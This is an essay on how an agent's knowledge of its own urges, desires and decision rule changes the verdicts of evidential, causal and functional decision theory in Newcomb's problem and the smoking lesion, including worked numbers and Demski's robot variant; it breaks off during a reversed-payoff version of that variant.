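# What an agent knows about its own decision procedure in Newcomb-like problems

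## The standard cases and what they leave unsaid

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Rival decision theories agree on almost every ordinary choice, so philosophers compare them using invented cases where they disagree. The best known is Newcomb's problem, where a person must choose between boxes that a predictor filled after forecasting that choice. Two others that come up often are the smoking lesion, where the same thing causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, and blackmail by someone who can foresee whether the victim will pay. Writers on these cases usually state the sums of money and the probabilities with some care. They say much less about what the agent knows about itself, such as whether it can recognise its own urges, knows the rule by which it decides, or can foresee its own choice. This matters because a theory's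 verdict may depend on whether the agent knows these things.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) recounts how Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993. The usual wording today is close to that of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

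| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one, so two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it pays more whatever the predictor did. But the predictor is usually right, so most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000 and most who take both leave with $1,000.

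### What each theory computes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose expected value is highest given the news that it performs it. Write A for an act, S for a state of the world that bears on the outcome, and U for the value of an outcome. Then EDT scores each act by

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

where Σ means "add up over all the states" and P(S | A), the probability of S given A, is P(S and A) divided by P(A). The division makes sense only if the agent gives the act some probability above zero, a detail that will matter for agents who are sure what they are going to do.

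Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works the sum as follows, and most authors would do it the same way:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and by a wide margin. The margin survives with much worse predictors. Let R be the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is then worth R × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth a certain $1,000 plus a chance of 1 − R at the million. One-boxing comes out ahead when

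R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Collecting the terms in R on the left gives 2R × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. At R = 0.5005, both acts have an expected value of $500,500. A predictor only slightly better than chance is enough because the sure thousand is so small compared with the million. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would rise to 0.55.

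Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor were nearly infallible, and he presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts that everybody would. EDT recommends one-boxing at that accuracy, since the expected values are $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. Several recent authors set the accuracy at 90%, which is high enough to make one-boxing tempting without making the predictor magical.

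Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. It has several formulations. David Lewis's uses what he called dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. Writing K for such a hypothesis, CDT scores an act by

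U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

This formula uses P(K) as the weight, whereas EDT uses a probability conditional on the act. Robert Stalnaker had earlier proposed using the probability of a conditional, "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Since the agent's act cannot affect the prediction, that probability equals the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and the formulations agree about Newcomb's problem.

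Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the opaque box. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which comes to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p, even if the predictor is 99.99% accurate. Howard Sobel argued that this would hold even if the prediction were certain to be right. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) reasoned that whether or not the million was already there for him, taking one box would leave him a thousand poorer than taking both.

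If an agent is 90% sure the opaque box is empty (p = 0.1), CDT values two-boxing at $101,000, the same value EDT gives when the predictor is right 90% of the time. The theories disagree about the value of one-boxing. Under CDT, one-boxing has the same 10% chance at the million but without the thousand, so it is worth $100,000. Under EDT, the agent raises its probability that the box is full to 90% when it supposes that it takes only that box, so one-boxing is worth $900,000.

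Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third rule. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed function and to choose the output that would have the best results if that function produced it wherever the function is computed or modelled. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. A good predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so when an FDT agent supposes that its function yields "one box", it supposes that the predictor's model yielded "one box" too. With the 90% predictor, FDT gives the same expected values as EDT, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so the agent takes one box. FDT's reasoning differs from EDT's, however, and in the smoking lesion it agrees with CDT. A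 lesion does not model anybody's decisions, so an FDT agent treats the chance of cancer as the same whichever act it considers.

FDT assumes that the agent thinks of its deliberation as computing one particular function, and that its picture of the world contains a term for that function's output. The agent need not know the output in advance, just as a person can write down "6288 + 1048" before doing the addition. It also needs a model of what else in the world depends on that output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory way of building such a model from observation. FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how the predictor works. Neal describes one who sorts people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predicts that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. Such a predictor probably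 does not model the agent's function at all. If it does not, the correlation between its prediction and the agent's choice is merely statistical. FDT ignores such correlations, so an FDT agent would have no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind.

### When one fact makes another uninformative

Much of the dispute over EDT concerns a relation between probabilities that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named *screening off*. A fact X screens off an act A from a state S when, once X is known, learning A no longer changes the probability of S. In symbols, P(S | A and X) = P(S | X).

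The standard example is a barometer. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), a fall in air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings a storm. To illustrate with invented figures, the pressure falls on 200 of 1,000 days. The needle drops on 180 of those days and on 80 of the other 800. Storms follow on 70% of the days when the pressure falls and on 5% of the rest, whether or not the needle drops.

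For someone who sees only the needle, the chance of a storm is 50% when the needle drops (130 of 260 days) and about 7% when it stays up. If that person has already heard on the radio that the pressure has fallen, the chance is 70% whether the needle has dropped or stuck. The needle is still correlated with storms in general, but this person learns nothing more from it.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about the contents of the opaque box but doesn't cause them, like a barometer reading before a storm. Suppose the agent knows, before choosing, some fact that screens off the choice from the prediction. The probability q that the opaque box contains the million is then the same given either act. EDT values one-boxing at q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The question for EDT is therefore whether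 the agent knows any such fact, and the most likely candidates are facts about the agent itself.

### What an agent can know about itself

Self-knowledge, in what follows, covers five kinds of thing, and a case can grant or withhold each of them.

- The agent's urges. It notices a felt pull towards an act before it has decided. One of Neal's examples is a person who feels an initial inclination to take one box but means to think some more.
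- Its beliefs and desires. Ellery Eells, who defended EDT by an argument of the screening-off type, assumed that agents choose by their beliefs and desires and know what these are. Lewis and John Pollock replied that some agents lack this knowledge, and that a theory of rational choice should prescribe the right act for them as well.
- Its decision rule, meaning the principle that takes it from beliefs and desires to a choice. Paul Horwich pointed out that an agent may know its beliefs and desires perfectly well and still doubt that it chooses by maximising expected utility. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates these formally, with one variable for the agent's picture of the world and another for the decision theory it follows.
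- Its program, meaning the exact steps by which it gets from what it is given to what it does. Two programs can follow the same rule and reach their answers by different calculations. FDT asks for something near to this, since the agent must represent the function that it computes.
- Its coming choice. The agent gives some probability, perhaps certainty, to its taking one box. Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have such probabilities while it is still deliberating, and James Joyce held that it can.

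An agent can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. It might have its complete source code and still not know what it will choose, because it has not yet done the calculation. Another agent might predict its own choices quite well from long habit without knowing what rule it follows.

The usual wording of Newcomb's problem settles none of the five. In it, the agent is only said to know the sums of money, the rule the predictor used to fill the boxes, and how reliable the predictor is. This description fits both a lifelong follower of CDT who knows that they follow it and someone who has no idea how they make decisions.

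Neal, unusually, makes a condition on the agent part of the problem. He distinguishes the predictor's accuracy as an outside observer would measure it over many people from the accuracy the agent should expect in its own case. EDT requires the agent's own figure, worked out from everything the agent knows, but the 90% in the sums above is the observer's. Neal makes the two agree by requiring that nothing the agent knows should change its probability that the prediction is right, given the act it chooses. The things it may know include felt inclinations, memories of a hated decision theory course and the progress of its own deliberation. In effect, he stipulates that no self-knowledge screens off the act from the prediction. This justifies the expected values of $900,000 and $101,000, but it excludes the agents Eells and his critics were arguing about.

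The condition can also fail in a simple case of Neal's. Suppose every player chooses with a random device. Half set it to take one box with probability 0.8, and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee what the device will choose. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and two-boxing for everyone else, so it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. An EDT agent that goes by this record alone would value one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Now suppose the agent also knows that it has settled on 0.8 and how the predictor works. It can deduce that the million is in the box. If it then reconsiders, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so EDT favours taking both. The payoffs and the predictor's record are the same in both calculations, but the agent's knowledge of its own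 plan has reversed EDT's recommendation.

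## The smoking lesion when the agent notices its own urge

The smoking lesion depends on whether the agent can tell that it wants a cigarette, which takes less self-knowledge than knowing its own plan. Most versions of the case don't specify whether it can, and EDT's recommendation reverses depending on the answer.

### The case and its payoffs

By the 1950s the high rate of cancer among smokers was common knowledge. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recounts in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that tobacco companies suggested smoking was not to blame, because a genetic disposition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking. EDT appears to advise those people to stop, because smoking would still be a sign of the disposition.

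Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms and assign payoffs to it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

Smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining whether or not the agent gets cancer, so it dominates, and both CDT and FDT recommend it. EDT compares the probability of cancer given each act. Avoiding cancer is worth a thousand times as much as smoking, so EDT recommends refraining whenever the probability of cancer is more than 0.1 percentage points higher given smoking than given refraining. Several defences of EDT below fail to show that the difference is that small.

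Yudkowsky and Soares specify that the agent can neither observe nor control the lesion, but not whether it can observe its own love of smoking.

### The same population with and without introspection

To calculate EDT's values, we need to know how common the lesion is and how strongly it correlates with smoking. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and that 90% of people with the lesion have an urge to smoke, compared with 10% of people without the lesion. Among people with the urge, 80% smoke, compared with 10% of people without the urge. The lesion affects smoking only through the urge. Out of 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

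| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 144 | 64 | 208 |
| Urge, refrains | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| No urge, smokes | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| No urge, refrains | 18 | 648 | 666 |

First take an agent that knows these statistics but has no idea whether it has the urge. Of the 282 smokers, 146 have the lesion, which is 51.8%. Of the 718 people who refrain, 54 have it, which is 7.5%. The chance of cancer is then 51.7% given smoking (0.99 × 0.518 + 0.01 × 0.482) and 8.4% given refraining. EDT's values are:

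- Smoking: 0.4826 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = about $484,000
- Refraining: 0.9163 × $1,000,000 = about $916,000

EDT recommends refraining by a margin of about $433,000.

Suppose the agent notices that it has the urge. It is then one of the 260 people in the first two rows, of whom 180 (69.2%) have the lesion. The percentage is the same among those who go on to smoke (144 of 208) and those who refrain (36 of 52), so the urge screens off smoking from the lesion. The agent's chance of cancer is 68.8% whether or not it smokes.

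| What the agent knows | Chance of lesion if it smokes | Chance of lesion if it refrains | EDT value of smoking | EDT value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its urge | 51.8% | 7.5% | $483,624 | $916,295 |
| It has the urge | 69.2% | 69.2% | $312,538 | $311,538 |
| It has no urge | 2.7% | 2.7% | $964,514 | $963,514 |

Once the agent knows whether it has the urge, smoking is worth exactly $1,000 more than refraining either way. An agent that notices the urge learns that its prospects are much worse than it thought, but refraining would not improve them.

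Smoking has an expected value $1,000 higher than refraining in all three rows, so CDT recommends it. An agent that knows nothing about its urge gives the lesion its overall probability of 20%, so the expected value under CDT is $795,000 for smoking and $794,000 for refraining.

### The tickle defence

The second calculation is an instance of the tickle defence, the argument that an agent who notices its own urge gets no further bad news from acting on it, and that EDT therefore agrees with CDT.

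1. The lesion leads people to smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. The agent can tell whether it has this urge.
3. So the agent knows, before choosing, a fact that screens off smoking from the lesion.
4. The agent's chance of cancer is therefore the same whichever act it supposes itself to perform.
5. Smoking is worth $1,000 more at any fixed chance of cancer, so EDT recommends smoking.

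Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, developed arguments of this kind in the early 1980s. Arif Ahmed defended a version of them in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) describes a tickle as a reliable signal of an underlying state. In his example, a person feels a tickle in the little finger of the left hand whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Someone who has felt the tickle learns nothing more about the box from their own choice.

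Real people seldom get such a convenient signal, so we need a reason to suppose that the agent has one. Eells answered that a common cause can make a rational person act only by giving that person beliefs and desires that make the act look best. He also assumed that the agent believes this about itself. The agent's beliefs and desires then take the place of the tickle, which is the idea behind his metatickle defence. Ahmed argues that this is the plausible way to imagine a lesion that causes smoking, since addictive drugs are also thought to act on desire, through the brain's reward pathway.

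If the defence succeeds, the smoking lesion is not a counterexample to EDT. Eells argued more broadly in *Rational Decision and Causality* that EDT gives the same advice as CDT in all the alleged counterexamples. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the defence yields a version of EDT that smokes, but point out that this version also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Someone who favours EDT because it takes one box would therefore lose that reason by adopting the defence.

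The last step of the argument uses the fact that smoking dominates refraining. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, shows what can happen when neither act dominates. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes the word "popcorn", too fast for him to notice, when and only when there is popcorn to buy. He is so suggestible that he expects to go to the lobby only if the signal has influenced him. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there isn't. Going is also strong evidence that there is some, so EDT recommends it. When he notices this, he becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. Sobel allows that this process might end with the man's act giving him no further evidence about the popcorn. EDT would still recommend going, although he started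 with only a near certainty that the popcorn had sold out.

Sobel's case is a serious objection to Eells's general claim that EDT and CDT agree. The objection does not apply to the smoking lesion, where smoking is better by $1,000 at every probability of cancer.

### Agents who do not know what they want

*Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983), by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, attacked the argument, but David Lewis had already made the objection that critics repeat most often. Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind. But he thought a decision theory should also serve agents who lack that knowledge. Such an agent is in the first row of the figures above, where following EDT means giving up $1,000 to avoid a piece of bad news.

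Eells largely conceded the point. He claimed that EDT gives correct advice to a decision maker who monitors his own deliberation, but he admitted, in a passage Sobel quotes, that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents."

Ahmed goes further and, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that someone without full information about their own beliefs and desires could not apply a decision theory at all. Schwarz rejects this in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's chapter about such cases. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value, given the beliefs and desires it actually has. An agent could always do this without knowing those beliefs and desires, much as a person can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Schwarz adds that such agents are not far-fetched, since many popular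 psychological theories hold that people act on desires they are unaware of.

Some agents do know their desires, and for them the defence looks strong. Fallenstein, writing on a forum for AI alignment researchers, was uneasy about using the smoking lesion against EDT for this reason. An AI system would know its own utility function, which specifies how much it values each outcome. It would therefore know whether it values smoking, and if it took that into account it would make the right choice. This assumes the system can read its utility function, which a designer could prevent.

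Ahmed also suggests that an agent who doesn't know its desires could discover them by deliberating. As it settles on smoking, it becomes confident that it will smoke, and so learns that it has the desire. Schwarz replies that this knowledge comes too late. If the agent is certain it will smoke, it has already made up its mind, and EDT can no longer assign a value to refraining, because refraining has probability zero. If the agent is only fairly confident, learning for certain that it will smoke would still be bad news.

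Skyrms raised a related difficulty by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. Huttegger sets this out for Newcomb's problem, and the same reasoning applies to the smoking lesion. Suppose the agent begins undecided and learns about its desires only by watching which way it leans. At the start, smoking is strong evidence of the lesion, so EDT favours refraining and the agent leans that way. As it becomes more confident that it will refrain, it learns more about itself, and the difference in the chance of cancer between smoking and refraining shrinks. When that difference is exactly 0.1 percentage points, EDT values the acts equally, so the agent has no reason to move further and ends up almost sure to refrain. Deliberation has removed nearly all of the correlation between smoking and cancer, but EDT still does not recommend smoking.

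### Defences that do not need introspection

Several philosophers have tried to defend EDT without assuming that the agent can feel its urge. Huw Price holds that an agent that regards something as evidentially dependent on its own choice must also regard it as causally dependent on that choice. On this view, someone who is convinced that smoking cannot cause the lesion should not treat their own decision to smoke as a sign of it, even if smoking is a sign of it in other people. The 51.8% and 7.5% in the table describe the population, and an agent that is still deciding should not apply them to itself.

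If Price is right, Newcomb's problem is suspect too, because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box but has no effect on it. Schwarz thinks a person could reasonably believe they were in that situation, and he gives an example. You swallow a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter tells you that you faced the same two boxes yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he filled the opaque box today only if you took one box then. If you believe him, what you do now is good evidence of what you did yesterday, and so of what is in the box, but you would not think you were changing what you did yesterday. This seems to me a good reason to doubt Price's general principle.

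 Even so, it leaves open whether smokers should think of themselves as part of the population in the table.

Ahmed's second argument assumes only that the agent knows why it would refrain. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than refraining, and knows that if it refrains, this will be its reason. If it refrains, it learns only that it is the sort of agent that avoids bad news. That has nothing to do with the lesion, so refraining is not good news, which contradicts the starting assumption. A forum post, *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, contains the similar idea that refraining because you dislike cigarettes is good news, but refraining to avoid cancer is neutral.

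Schwarz doubts Ahmed's argument and offers a version of the case where it fails. In this version, people with the gene have such an overwhelming desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without it have a weak desire at most. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know this. It believes that everyone with the gene ends up smoking, so refraining would make it highly confident that it is safe, and EDT recommends refraining. Ahmed's argument fails here because the agent doesn't know its own desires, and so doesn't know whether smoking would be worse news given those desires. Schwarz is not fully convinced that his version is coherent, though he thinks it looks acceptable.

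*Egan and Agents* contains a more direct repair. The agent checks whether a state depends evidentially but not causally on its act. If so, it replaces its real conditional probabilities with equal, fictive ones. In the smoking lesion, this makes the chance of cancer the same for both acts, so smoking comes out $1,000 ahead. However, the agent needs causal knowledge to run the check, and much of EDT's appeal was that it didn't require any.

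### A faint or ambiguous urge

The worked example assumed that the agent knew for certain whether it had the urge. Real urges are often faint, and a person might mistake boredom or hunger for a craving. Suppose the agent's sense of its own urge is right 95% of the time, and it senses an urge.

Of the 1,000 people, 284 would sense an urge, of whom 247 have it and 37 don't. Most of the 247 smoke, and most of the 37 refrain. About 40% of those who sense an urge and still refrain never had one, and their risk of having the lesion is low. Refraining is therefore evidence that the agent misread itself. The chance of the lesion is 68.0% if the agent smokes and 42.4% if it refrains, so under EDT, smoking is worth about $325,000 and refraining about $574,000.

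Better introspection narrows the gap slowly. If the agent is right 99% of the time, EDT still favours refraining by about $71,000. With these figures, EDT recommends smoking to an agent that senses an urge only if the agent is mistaken less than about once in 8,000 cases. The requirement is this strict because avoiding cancer is worth a thousand times as much as smoking. If smoking were worth $300,000, EDT would recommend it to an agent that was right 95% of the time.

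A defender of EDT can object that these figures let the urge influence people without their noticing, since people with the urge smoke 80% of the time even if they haven't noticed it. If the agent's choice depended only on what it sensed, the choice would give it no further evidence about the urge, and EDT would recommend smoking no matter how poor the agent's introspection was. Eells's assumption that the lesion works through a rational evaluation of beliefs and desires is meant to rule out such hidden influence. But Lewis had in mind agents whose motives influence them without their noticing.

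### A lesion that makes the hand slip

The tickle defence also assumes that the lesion has no further effect on behaviour once the agent decides. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the lesion also affects whether people act on their intentions. Suppose that 5% of people with the lesion who decide not to smoke end up smoking anyway, and that everyone else always does what they decide.

Of the 260 people who have the urge and know it, 180 have the lesion. Of those 180, 144 decide to smoke and 36 decide to refrain, but on average 1.8 of the 36 smoke anyway. The chance of the lesion is now 69.5% among people who smoke and 68.1% among people who refrain. This gap of 1.4 percentage points is enough for EDT to favour refraining by about $12,400.

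Ahmed replies that this misdescribes the agent's options. If its hand may slip, the agent chooses between something like trying to smoke and trying not to, rather than between smoking and not smoking. Given the urge, people with and without the lesion decide to smoke equally often, so the decision is no evidence of the lesion. EDT then values deciding to smoke at $312,538 and deciding to refrain, which carries a small chance of smoking by accident, at about $311,573. EDT therefore favors smoking by about $965, and Schwarz agrees that this seems right.

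Other defenders of EDT exclude such cases from the start. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) assumes that an agent with a use for decision theory must regard any slips between its choices and its acts as symmetric. A lesion that makes people smoke against their decision, but never makes them abstain against it, breaks this condition. Sobel thought asymmetric slips could be perfectly natural. In his popcorn case, a man who has firmly decided to stay in his seat might still walk to the lobby under the influence of the signal.

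Ahmed's reply assumes that the lesion does not directly affect the decision. If the lesion also biased the agent's reasoning, for instance by making arguments for smoking seem more persuasive than they are, deciding to smoke would itself be a symptom of the lesion. EDT would then recommend smoking only if the agent knew about the bias as well as its urge.

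## The smoking lesion when the agent does not know its own desires

The tickle defence does not help an agent that cannot tell whether it wants to smoke, and EDT advises such an agent to refrain. In the forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that this is still not a fair objection to EDT because the classic case is ill-posed. The case assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often than others, but if they followed EDT, they would see the same statistics as everyone else and would not smoke.

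### When everyone follows the same theory

Suppose that all 1,000 people in the previous section's example follow EDT, cannot sense their urges and believe the figures given there. Each of them calculates that refraining is better by about $433,000, so nobody smokes, and the figures they relied on are false.

With exploration, each person takes each available act with some small random probability. If 1% of people smoke by accident, there are about ten smokers, and about two of them have the lesion. This is the same 20% rate as in the whole population, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. For anyone who learns these figures, smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining under EDT, as it is under CDT. They will all start to smoke, and the lesion will still be no more common among smokers than among the few who refrain by accident. The only stable outcome is therefore that everyone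 chooses to smoke, as CDT recommends.

Sjölander reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which each equation specifies what determines one variable. An agent's act may depend on the lesion, on the decision theory it follows and on its picture of the world. But if the agent follows EDT or CDT, the theory and the picture together determine the act, so the lesion has no further influence on it. Sjölander concludes that the lesion can affect smoking only if some people follow neither theory. He also proves that if everyone's picture of the world is correct, all EDT agents choose the same act, and so do all CDT agents.

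This result depends on two features of the model. First, the lesion does not influence which theory people follow or what they believe. Sjölander considers this assumption reasonable but allows that it could be dropped, in which case a lesion that made people underrate the danger of smoking could change what EDT agents do. Second, agents score each act by its average utility across the population, so a person who loves cigarettes and a person who hates them get the same answer. If they used their own tastes instead, the lesion could affect smoking by changing those tastes.

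Sjölander also notices what he calls a touch of circularity in EDT. The expected utility of smoking depends on who smokes, but who smokes depends on the expected utilities that people calculate. He answers that each agent has a picture of the world before anyone acts, and this picture helps to cause the acts. The facts may then come to match the picture. In the population above, they do not match it until everyone smokes.

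To keep the classic case, one can suppose that the agent is one EDT follower among many people who decide in other ways. Neal likewise assumes a mix of decision makers in Newcomb's problem. He points out that perfectly rational participants would all choose alike, which would make prediction trivial, so a valid version needs some participants who are not perfectly rational. He expects much of the predictor's skill to come from working out how each person makes decisions, rationally or not.

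A mixed population makes the statistics of the smoking lesion possible, but it is unclear whether they apply to the agent. In Sjölander's basic model, the lesion makes no difference to what EDT followers do. An agent that knows it follows EDT therefore has no reason to treat its own smoking as a symptom, however strong the correlation is among other people. For EDT and CDT to recommend different actions, the agent would have to know neither its decision rule nor its urges.

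The lesion might instead damage people's reasoning. In the forum discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, one participant argues that this makes the question ill-defined, because someone with the lesion may be unable to carry out some strategies, or may succeed only some of the time.

### Robots that cannot read their own preferences

Demski repairs the problem by giving the agents different tastes and keeping them from knowing their own. A factory has built two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The other robots value it at −1, because cigarettes cost something. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes, but leaves the others alone. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

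| | Smokes and is destroyed | Smokes and survives | Abstains and is destroyed | Abstains and survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | +10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

Smoke-lovers never survive and the other robots always do, so half of these outcomes cannot happen. The impossible outcomes still matter because no robot knows which type it is.

This ignorance comes from how the robots work. Each has an *epistemic module*, which holds its beliefs about the world, and a *decision module*, which combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to score each act. The epistemic module has no information about the utility function and cannot observe the decision module. A smoke-lover therefore counts smoking as worth +10 when it scores its options, while believing that there is only a 50% chance that it is a smoke-lover. It has no urge that it could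 notice and can learn about its tastes only from what it does, so the tickle defence does not apply.

If the robots follow CDT, each gives itself a 50% chance of destruction whether or not it smokes, and values abstaining at −50. Smoke-lovers value smoking at −40, so they smoke, while the other robots value it at −51, so they abstain.

If the robots follow EDT, the stable outcome is for smoke-lovers to smoke just often enough that EDT values smoking and abstaining equally. If all the smoke-lovers smoked and no other robots did, smoking would be a sure sign of destruction and abstaining a sure sign of survival. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at −90 and abstaining at 0, so it would stop. If robots instead smoked only through exploration, smoking would be no evidence about whether a robot will be destroyed. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would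 start. Demski suggests that a little noise in each robot's calculations would produce the stable mixture of smoking and abstaining.

This resembles the resting point in Skyrms's model of deliberation, except that the balance is in a whole population instead of one mind. The population is also consistent, since every robot follows EDT and their own choices produce the statistics they use.

### How often the smoke-lovers smoke

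A commenter on Demski's post worked out the frequencies and found that a simulation agreed with them. Let n be the share of robots that are smoke-lovers, p the probability that a smoke-lover smokes, and ε (epsilon) the small rate of exploration. The other robots smoke only at the rate ε, because smoking costs them something and is also bad news. A smoke-lover's values under EDT are:

- V(smoke) = 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smokes)
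- V(abstain) = −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstains)

These are equal when

P(smoke-lover | smokes) − P(smoke-lover | abstains) = 0.1

Smoke-lovers must be 10 percentage points more common among robots that smoke than among robots that abstain. The figure is 10 because smoking is worth a tenth as much as avoiding destruction.

Suppose that smoke-lovers smoke much more often than ε. Almost every robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover, so the probability of being one given smoking is about 1, and the probability given abstaining must be 0.9. The other robots must therefore make up a tenth of those that abstain. They are a share 1 − n of all robots and nearly all of them abstain, while the share of all robots that abstain is 1 − pn. So

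1 − n = 0.1 × (1 − pn)

which gives pn = 10n − 9, and therefore

p = 10 − 9/n

For example, if 950 of 1,000 robots are smoke-lovers, the other 50 must be a tenth of the abstainers. So 500 robots abstain, and 450 of these are smoke-lovers. The remaining 500 smoke-lovers smoke, which is 52.6% of all smoke-lovers.

The formula gives zero when n is 0.9 and a negative number below that, so it works only if more than 90% of robots are smoke-lovers. When the share is smaller, smoke-lovers can smoke only at some small multiple of the exploration rate. Call the multiple k, so that p = kε. Hardly any robots smoke, so the abstainers are almost the whole population, and the probability of being a smoke-lover given abstaining is about n. Given smoking, it must be n + 0.1. The robots that smoke include smoke-lovers and others in the ratio kn to 1 − n, since ε cancels out, so

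kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

Collecting the terms in k gives

k = (n + 0.1)(1 − n) / (0.9n − n²) = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

Half of Demski's robots are smoke-lovers, so k is 1 + 1/2, or 1.5. If the exploration rate is 1%, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. Among 10,000 robots, 75 smoke-lovers and 50 others smoke. Smoke-lovers make up 60% of the robots that smoke and 49.9% of those that abstain, so the gap is very nearly the required 10 points.

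| Share of robots that are smoke-lovers | How often an EDT smoke-lover smokes, with 1% exploration |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2.25% |
| 50% | about 1.5% |
| 80% | about 2.25% |
| 95% | about 53% |
| 99% | about 91% |

EDT smoke-lovers smoke freely only when nearly all robots are smoke-lovers. A robot in such a population is already almost sure that the hunter will destroy it, so smoking can only slightly raise its estimate of that risk.

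The hunter destroys every smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, so a smoke-lover that abstains gets −100 instead of −90. When half the robots are smoke-lovers, 98.5% of the smoke-lovers that follow EDT abstain. Those that follow CDT nearly always smoke, and end up 10 better off. An advocate of EDT therefore can't argue that agents who follow it end up richer, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem.

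Demski argues that *updateless choice*, in which an agent picks a policy using the beliefs it had before it received its evidence, wouldn't help either. The robots receive no evidence about their type before they act, so they have no less informed beliefs to go back to. One commenter suggested an exception. If a robot could replace itself with a CDT agent that had access to the robot's true utility function, both types might do so, and the smoke-lovers would then smoke.

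The reply was that the other robots would refuse. Such a robot's decision module treats smoking as bad, but its epistemic module assigns a 50% chance that the replacement would be a smoke-lover and smoke. The robot would rather build a replacement explicitly programmed to dislike smoking. But choosing that replacement would be evidence of the robot's own type, so the original problem returns. The commenter conceded the point.

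### Reversing the payoffs

Another commenter argued that the same kind of ignorance can be used to argue against CDT. In this version, the hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers and no other robots, but the robots don't care whether they survive. Smoking gives a smoke-lover +10 but later makes it ill, which is worth −100, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking is therefore worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter is about to destroy and −90 to one that will survive. The other robots value smoking at −100. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

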